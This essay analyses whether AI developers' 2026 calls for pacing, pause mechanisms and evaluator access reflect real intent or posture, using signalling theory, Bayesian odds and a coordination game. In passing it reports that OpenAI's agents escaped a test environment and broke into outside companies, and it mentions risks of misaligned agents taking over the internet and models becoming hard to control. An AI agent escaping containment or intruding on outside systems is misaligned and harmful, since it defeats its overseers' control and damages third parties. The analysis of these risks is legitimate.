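# Whether public safety demands by AI developers reveal intent or only posture

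## What public safety demands are and how they can inform

A public safety demand is an AI developer's public request that a government, its rivals or the whole industry adopt a safety measure. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) made several such demands in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first asked for a worldwide way to slow or pause development and later for a US law to govern its pace. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked other developers to agree on limits to how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI (now called SpaceXAI) spoke in favor of slower development, and scientists at Meta signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown.

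The same companies kept building. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. An outsider therefore has to decide how far a company's call for restraint counts as evidence of its intent when the company is accelerating its own work.

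### Demands, commitments, forecasts and warnings

A published commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct, such as "We will admit outside evaluators." "The law should oblige every developer to admit them" is a demand. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, and a warning is a claim about a harm that may follow if nobody acts. Unlike a demand, neither has to be addressed to anyone. People can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, and a commitment by comparing it with the developer's later conduct. A demand is harder to check because someone else has to fulfil it. The best opportunity to check it comes when that party starts to act, because observers can then see whether the developer helps or obstructs.

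Company statements usually mix forecasts, warnings, commitments and demands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made all four. He forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents (AI programs acting against their makers' intentions) might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's). He also called on governments to make his competitors do the same, which is a demand.

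A reader can believe a warning about AI and still doubt the demand that comes with it, or the reverse. IFP, a Washington think tank, identified three claims in the July employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building an option to slow down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It thought the resulting speed-up and dangers were less well understood, but still judged some preparatory policy warranted. These findings help a reader judge whether the demand is wise, but evidence about automation can't settle whether the companies behind it want Washington to grant it.

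### Who asked whom for what in 2026

The sequence began on 4 June with an Anthropic blog post, "When AI Builds Itself", by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute (Quartz, 2026). The post argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that people could lose control of the result. It told leading developers and governments that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The request was conditional, because Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) puts this warning near the top. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits Anthropic with being the first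 frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic was asking for the option to pause, so creating the mechanism would not have required anyone to slow down immediately.

Six days later Amodei asked the US government to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and require tests of advanced models for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also mentions wage insurance and a wider social safety net among his proposals, but those are economic policy.

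On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 28 July employees of several developers published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. The statement had 1,171 signatories at one early count and later more than 1,300. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment.

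A letter from employees is not strictly a developer's demand, but this one became a demand of OpenAI and Anthropic when both companies endorsed it within about a day. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic's endorsement was warmer than OpenAI's. Anthropic said it supported the letter, which Amodei and several co-founders had signed, and linked it to its own June research. OpenAI wrote that the world would perhaps need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that compares signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. A substantial number at Meta also signed, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously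 missing.

Amodei published his September essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday the 12th. Its three steps have three different addressees:

- Every frontier company should admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic would do so at once, and governments should oblige the rest.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
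- The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

He said pacing meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that third parties should confirm that they were safe. He was careful to say that it did not mean halting training.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which came the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and made one commitment, that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Hassabis replied at 7 p.m. and was the most guarded, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later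 said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That remark withdraws much of his earlier agreement, since Amodei had asked for slower improvement of the models as well as slower release.

The most detailed demand of the year came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. Public agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models and could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, a wait that Amodei compared to a reactor's control rod (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Nobody could train or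 deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wanted American states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also backed three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The demands came with commitments, including a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

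In that essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas in the June post his company had wanted the option of a pause. The two positions can be reconciled, though with some tension, because the option might go unused and giving a government the power to stop one unsafe model would not stop the whole field. A reader who remembers only that Anthropic "called for a pause" has the demand wrong, and will misjudge any later evidence about whether the company meant it.

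A few hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. It contains two principles for standards that developers would share. The first is a limit, which could rise over time, on how intelligent "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI proposed locating the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations, and committed to publishing its own figures. It wanted the test for the first threshold to concern monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

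The two November demands address different audiences, which matters more than their difference in tone. Amodei asked for legislation, while OpenAI addressed fellow developers and gave government no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists what OpenAI left open: where the first limit should lie, who would verify that laboratories respect it, and what would happen to one that did not. Congress can vote on a request for legislation, but it is hard to say what would count as granting a request for shared standards with no verifier and no penalty, so an outsider has much less chance of catching OpenAI working for or against it.

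### Three separate questions

When a developer asks for a law that would slow every developer down, an outsider might want to learn whether the developer wants the law to pass, whether it will restrain itself, or what its reasons are. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often treat them as a single question about sincerity.

A company may want the law it asks for and still keep racing until that law takes effect. This is conditional intent, a willingness to restrain oneself if rivals are restrained too. Axios likened the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A developer in that position loses by slowing alone and may gain if all slow together, so it has good reason to ask for a common rule but no reason to follow it early.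 Unconditional intent, a willingness to hold back whatever rivals do, is much stronger, and a company might have it without caring about legislation. A company might also make a self-serving demand, which it wants granted for commercial advantage and not for the safety reason it gives, perhaps because compliance would burden smaller competitors more. The remaining possibility is empty posture, a demand made in order to be seen asking.

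Before any law passes, the first, third and fourth of these companies may look alike from outside, since each asks for restraint while it builds. The common complaint that a developer's conduct contradicts its words is therefore weaker than it seems. Continued building counts against unconditional intent, but it is little evidence of whether the developer would welcome a rule that bound everybody.

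David Sacks, a former Trump official, conflated these matters on the night of 12 September. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, the public would know the whole thing was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Those two explanations imply different intentions. A company seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to its own benefit, wants its demand granted, while a company engaged in an election-season stunt may not. His dare is a fair test of whether the companies will restrain themselves alone, but failing it would not support his conclusion, because a company that honestly intended to slow down only under certain conditions would fail too. Amodei had openly stated in the essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over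 China allowed, though one may think that condition too convenient.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI backed the same three export bills as Amodei, and that lawmakers were negotiating to put them into defence legislation that had to pass before the end of the year. It is easy to believe that both companies wanted a measure so specific and so close to enactment, but harder to tell why. Their support fits two motives equally well, because keeping advanced chips out of China may allow more time for safety work, as Amodei argues, and also handicaps Chinese competitors.

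### Signals, pooling and separating

Economists and scholars of international politics use the term "signal" for any statement or act that an audience can observe and uses to infer something it cannot, such as the speaker's intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without losing anything or committing to anything. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if the sender backs down or fails to deliver.

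That definition needs one more condition. A sacrifice reveals something about the sender only if a sincere sender is more willing to make it than an insincere one. A company that cares nothing for safety may give up quite a lot for a reputation for caution if that reputation brings in enough customers. Below, "costly signal" means a signal that requires a sacrifice meeting this condition.

Theorists call it pooling when every kind of sender gives the same signal, so the audience learns nothing from it, and separating when different kinds give different signals, so the audience can tell them apart. Most real cases fall between the two.

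The July letter is a good example of pooling without dishonesty, since people with different views signed the same text. Among the signers whom Mowshowitz quotes, Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that survival required a coordinated slowdown, and his colleague Micah Carroll could imagine wanting even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", and a fourth, Dean Ball, did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as likely to destroy humanity, complained that the phrase about addressing "emerging risks" could refer equally well to models that break out of test environments and to machines that displace mankind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and approved of it because it brought in signatures. But because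 of that ambiguity, an outsider can infer from a signature that the signer favours preparation and almost nothing about what he would do with it.

How much a signal should move an outsider depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is from a sincere sender than from an insincere one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one writes beliefs as odds:

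odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A developer is "sincere" here if it wants its demand granted. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% belief that a developer is sincere, or odds of one to one. Suppose also that 90% of sincere developers would make a certain public demand, and that 80% of insincere ones would too, since asking requires no sacrifice and the audience approves. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so the demand raises the outsider's belief only to 53%. Now suppose the developer instead does something that requires a substantial sacrifice, which 60% of sincere developers would do and only 20% of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then three, which raises the outsider's belief from 50% to 75%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

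| Signal | Sincere developers who give it | Insincere developers who give it | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the outsider sees it | Belief if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demand | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Expensive act | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 33% |

As the last column shows, when nearly every developer makes a demand, making it is weak evidence of sincerity, but staying silent can be fairly good evidence of insincerity. In the example, 10% of sincere developers stay silent against 20% of insincere ones, so silence halves the odds that a developer is sincere, as does failing to perform the expensive act. This gives some reason to note who stayed silent in 2026, though a company may do so because it disagrees with the particular measure or because its lawyers worry about antitrust.

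The starting estimate also matters. Someone who gives sincerity only a 20% chance moves to 22% on hearing the demand and to 43% on seeing the act. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same events, both learn something, and still disagree about Anthropic at the end of the year.

Repeated demands from one company provide less evidence than their number suggests. If five demands were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, together they would raise an observer's probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 64%. But one company's demands are far from independent. Whatever motivated the first, whether honest alarm or public relations, probably also motivated the later ones, so they mostly repeat the same evidence. A later demand adds evidence when it includes something new that an insincere developer would want to avoid, such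 as a specific power for a specific agency.

Each of the three questions also needs its own ratio. Altman's agreement to admit evaluators may be fairly good evidence about whether OpenAI will accept a check on itself, but very weak evidence about whether it wants Congress to impose one on others.

The ratio for a given sentence also changes over time. In June, according to Axios, no other frontier lab had explicitly asked for a coordinated pause mechanism. By 12 September, Berkowitz observed, the midterm elections were 51 days off, legislators had discovered that cracking down on AI could win them votes, and publicly putting safety first was perhaps the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. By then, a developer that did not want slower progress had a strong reason to say it did. Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, joined in that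 Saturday. He may have changed his mind about the danger or he may have been responding to the polls, and his three words are about equally likely either way.

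## The view that the demands are posture

David Sacks doubted Anthropic's motives long before he dared the company to slow down in September. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, starts with a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks granted that mass unemployment and loss of control were "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Amodei hyped them well beyond the evidence, and he suspected "an agenda". People who share the suspicion disagree about what the agenda is. Some suspect the company of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, and others suspect that its demands are only posture. Critics often make both accusations together, but they are inconsistent when made about the same law, because only the first assumes that the developer wants it passed.

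### Rules that newcomers cannot afford

By October 2025 Sacks was accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Safety requirements take up a smaller share of a large developer's revenue because testing, audits and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same whatever the company's size. For example, a hypothetical compliance bill of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. On 30 November, in an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted, Sacks called the requirements in Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan could not work for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses.

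Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, made a similar complaint the same day. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules written for companies with large legal teams let the incumbents draft them and then shut out newcomers. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) extends the argument to open-source AI, which outsiders can download and modify. No central gatekeeper controls such models, so a law requiring one would remove the competitors that the largest laboratories can least control.

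Vice President JD Vance was less exact, calling the companies' requests "a little bit weird" and "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. He told anyone building Frankenstein to stop, and complained that businesses were begging for tools to defend themselves against Anthropic's newest models and not getting them. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, dismisses the vice president's scepticism as also an act, one that other ambitious Republicans may copy.

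Amodei answers the charge of capture by saying that his rules would leave small companies alone. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks legislators to spare firms that are not at the frontier. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing only for models above a threshold of computing power. The blog Tech Trenches, which is hostile to him, accepts that his November law would also apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier. These limits answer most of Sacks's point about small custom models. They don't answer Tech Trenches's preferred objection, that a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would pay the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. The exemption also leaves a safety gap. Axios pointed out that safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and customize until few guardrails remain. But a developer that asked for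 a rule broad enough to cover those models would invite the charge of capture.

The theory fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. An incumbent might well want compulsory audits, but the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor is harder to explain, because a company below the threshold would not have to wait and could use the time to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei reckons that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could be most of a lead. A leader might still want the rule if it feared that a rival was about to overtake it. Sacks's complaint in August has the same weakness. He was attacking Hassabis's plan for a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman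 and Musk had praised the plan. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted years of delay. But such delays would hold up Google's and Anthropic's models as well, so they are a better reason to oppose the plan than to doubt its backers' motives.

Even when a rule plainly favours the company proposing it, that does not establish the company's motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the company asking for restraint is currently winning the race. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules alone, but to show that the demand is self-serving, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic would stop wanting the rule if the advantage disappeared.

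### Statements that commit nobody

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies ask for too little. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published the week after the June post about an option to pause, calls the post's language "deliberately vague". It describes a two-part method. A company acknowledges many risks and benefits without committing to specifics, so that it can later deny having meant any of them. The company also shows concern to worried employees, politicians and journalists but confidence to investors and enthusiasts, and each group believes the company shares its priorities.

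ControlAI's evidence about Anthropic is a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that intended to stop once its rivals agreed to would give the same answer until then.

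The evidence about OpenAI is better. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's lead over China and pressing for federal law to override state rules. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington, OpenAI endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. In June Altman and a colleague wrote that the world should be able to slow frontier development "when needed", in a post that also restated OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher. These reversals suggest that OpenAI adjusts its position to its audience. But the Illinois liability bill, which ControlAI cites, is a poor example of empty posture, because the demand is self-serving and a company has good reason to want protection from liability.

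Amodei defends his earlier caution by saying that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. In his June policy essay, he wrote that the risks had become clear and it was time for binding rules. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal and for a plan on job losses. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model, but only because of four named risks and with protection against political favouritism. ControlAI's charge of vagueness therefore fits Anthropic's post of 4 June much better than its proposal of 10 June or its November outline of a law.

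The posture view still fits other developers, including OpenAI, which did not specify its limit, and Musk, whose September statement was three words long. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to getting "this balance right". Meta did not answer when TheWrap asked about the September plan, so there is no demand from the company to classify.

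In the June post, Anthropic made one small promise that outsiders can check. It said it would hold conversations with policymakers, researchers and civil society about slowing AI, and would publish the results. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who think a global pause is unworkable, replied that it looked forward to its invitation if the company was sincere.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suggests what a company might gain by making a demand it doesn't want granted. Tobacco firms held off regulation by calling for more research into present harms, and he argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe so that lawmakers will neglect discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them observed it, and that the president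 of the European Commission adopted their language of extinction within six months. He thinks it more likely that the companies noticed the story worked than that they planned it. If he is right, we would expect developers to avoid proposing rules about anything that is already happening. In his June essay, Amodei partly contradicts this by asking for limits on the government's purchase of personal data and for measures against job losses, though he doesn't mention deepfakes or discrimination.

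### Danger as advertisement

Critics suspect that warnings also serve as advertisements, because a model that can threaten the banking system must be very capable, and customers pay for capability. The technology writer Om Malik makes a subtle version of this argument in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). He writes that a mythos is a story people receive and don't verify, and that a safety company that gives its most powerful model that name is inviting people to accept its account without asking for the evaluations. Karolis Kaciulis of the security company Surfshark was blunter, telling TechRadar that warnings of a threat to humanity can be a "marketing move" and that the threat is fictional. He said this in September, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that incident makes it hard to call at least the milder dangers fictional.

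Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a "PR problem" and says people worry because the risks are real, but a marketer might say the same. A stronger reply to the view that the warnings are marketing is that a government may believe them and restrict the product. In June, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release too. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, but by September developers knew that talk of dangerous models could cost them sales, and they continued to issue warnings.

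This version of the marketing argument also explains warnings better than demands, since a company can boast of a frightening product without asking for an agency that could ban it. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, accounts for both. She told TheWrap that safety credibility is what Anthropic's investors "are being asked to pay for" and that an essay like Amodei's "reinforces the asset". If she is right, Anthropic profits from making the demand whether or not Congress grants it, so an outsider should give the demand less weight as evidence of intent. But the profit doesn't show that Anthropic would regret the law passing.

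### Launches, share offerings and chance

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case from timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering three days before the June post. Amodei's September essay came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned this, but says the calendar "keeps putting the fear and the fundraising in the same week". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the June policy essay arrived in the same week as Claude Fable 5. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that xAI, whose founder backed Amodei in September, had raised $20 billion.

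Whether this is suspicious depends on how many coincidences chance would produce. In the 183 days from 1 June to 30 November, Anthropic had at least seven launches or steps towards its offering: the confidential filing on 1 June, Fable 5 around 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the public prospectus on 26 October, Fable 5.2 on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. It made four main demands, on 4 June, 10 June, 12 September and 30 November. The table gives the chance that demands made on random days would coincide with those events at least as often as the real ones did.

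| What counts as a coincidence | Days that qualify | Demands that coincided | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 11 days of an event | 111 (61%) | 4 of 4 | 14% |
| The same, with one more launch in midsummer | 134 (73%) | 4 of 4 | 29% |
| Within 3 days of an event | 46 (25%) | 2 of 4 | 26% |

None of these results is remarkable, even though the calculation favors the critics. It uses a window of eleven days because that is the shortest that includes every demand, and it treats the two June demands as independent although they came six days apart. Counting them as one raises the figure in the top row from 14% to 22%. The test is uninformative for Google because the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, about one every eleven days, so almost anything Hassabis said in those weeks would have fallen close to a launch.

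Companies don't choose publication dates at random, but a new model may supply both the product and the reason for alarm, and a sincere chief executive might well publish when he expects the most attention. The market's reaction doesn't show whether the demands are sincere either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, and Tech Trenches concedes that it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay.

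How a company handles its share offering is more informative than the date of an essay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf complains that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, on the day he endorsed pacing, said that the state of safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI would wait. He may also have had commercial reasons, but a company that talked about danger to sell shares would not usually cite that danger as a reason to postpone the sale.

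### What a government's yes would reveal

Suppose Congress offered a developer the law it had requested. A self-serving developer would help pass it. A developer that was only posturing would back away, perhaps by finding flaws in the text or asking for a voluntary scheme instead. Backing away would therefore be strong evidence of posture and against the capture theory. Supporting the law would be strong evidence against posture, but it would not distinguish a self-serving developer from a sincere one, because a company that cared only about safety would support the law too.

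To tell those two motives apart, a government could offer the same law without the commercial advantage, perhaps by paying newcomers' compliance costs or charging every developer a fee in proportion to its revenue. A developer that wanted the law as a barrier to competitors would then lose interest, while one that wanted it for safety would have little reason to.

Washington's offers in 2026 were imperfect tests of whether AI developers meant their demands. The accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary, so a company that was only posturing could also have signed it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders offered a permanent ban on superintelligence, which was much more than Amodei had asked for. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts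 and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei had said that he opposed stopping development, so declining a ban would not mean backing down from his demands. Anthropic did not back down from them by negotiating its way out of the June export restrictions either, since those came without the independent testing that he had proposed.

Until there is a vote, bill text, money spent on passing it and private work towards a law are all evidence against empty posture. Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to Congress before the draft leaked in October, and a company that wanted no law would have had little reason to do so, whatever the bill's terms. By December, the accusation of empty posture was therefore hard to sustain against Anthropic, though it remained plausible against OpenAI's call for shared limits and Musk's brief endorsement. The accusation of regulatory capture is still open. Sacks, who co-chairs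 the president's council on science and technology, is well placed to test it. He could propose Amodei's law with a provision to pay startups' costs and see whether Anthropic still supported it.

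## The view that developers want what they ask for

Several of the people now asking for restraint were worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. Amodei dates his work on the risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic opened, and in his November essay he recalls being unsure whether to work in the field. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic grew from nothing in 2021 to annualized revenue of nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025. That year Amodei was also calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly rebuked him for it. Musk has also warned about AI for years. When he endorsed Amodei's September essay, he reposted his own 2023 warning, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports.

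This history makes it unlikely that anyone invented the fear for a share offering, but it is weaker evidence that developers want what they demand. Musk called for a moratorium in 2023 and then kept building. Amodei thought at the time that slowing down made little sense because studying such weak models would reveal little about how to control stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may well have been right, but although he has long believed in the danger, he began demanding a slower pace only in 2026, when his company was ahead and, as Karpf complains, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

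Altman, by contrast, wrote on 30 November that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", a remark that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. People reasonably give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's known leanings, but Altman himself pointed out the leaning here, and he gave up nothing by doing so.

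### What employees risked

Employees have sometimes had more to lose by making safety demands than their chief executives. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the Right to Warn letter. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to open an anonymous channel for concerns about risk, and to end retaliation against whistleblowers. Former OpenAI staff who broke their exit agreements could allegedly lose vested shares worth far more than their salaries, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’ About Risks*. Two weeks before the letter, Altman had said that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI would change it. But every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they still expected to be punished.

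Signing the July 2026 letter took less courage because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signers Nolan lists include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, so junior researchers at Anthropic who signed were agreeing with their boss. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. That is a modest goal, and there is little reason to doubt that they were sincere about it.

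Resigning costs more, since anyone who leaves gives up a salary and any unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that his employer and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His colleague Jon Benton had quit shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", as Business Standard reports. The resignations came just before the company's share offering and were probably not meant to help with its publicity. Both men left because they thought the industry was doing too little, so their departures are good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real, but also some evidence that the company was not acting on it as fully as they wished.

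In November more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that had become hard to control. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees said they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* includes the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

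What is true of the staff isn't automatically true of the company, but Amodei describes one way it could become so. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer has to keep employees who fear its product, and it would risk losing them if it helped defeat a law it had asked for. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they think the interviewer wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practices matter.

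### Requests from competitors

Companies that are behind have mostly not objected to pacing, as they would be expected to if it were a trick to protect the leader. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. That month Musk told *The Economist* that competitors should review one another's models before release, which would require xAI to show its unreleased models to OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said in September that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

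Agreement among companies in such different positions makes it harder to believe that the idea serves only Anthropic, though it may still serve all of them against newcomers. The details also tend to suit whoever proposes them. Peer review would give a company that had fallen behind an early look at the leaders' models. OpenAI's measure of progress, perplexity, comes from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the figures. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admitted the measure is difficult to compare between laboratories. The requests may still be sincere, since people commonly think of the solution that is easiest for them, but the pattern suggests that the companies are more likely to want restraint in general than one another's version of it.

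### Why a sincere developer might keep racing

A small game helps answer the objection that a company this frightened would stop, by showing why it might not. Two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to a developer, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

| What happens | Worth in the first game | Worth in the second game |
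|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It races while its rival restrains | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, both developers like mutual restraint best. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together while either can catch a hare alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. A developer that restrains can expect 4*p*. If it races, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which comes to 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good when

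4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back expects a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. It therefore races, even though it would most prefer that both hold back.

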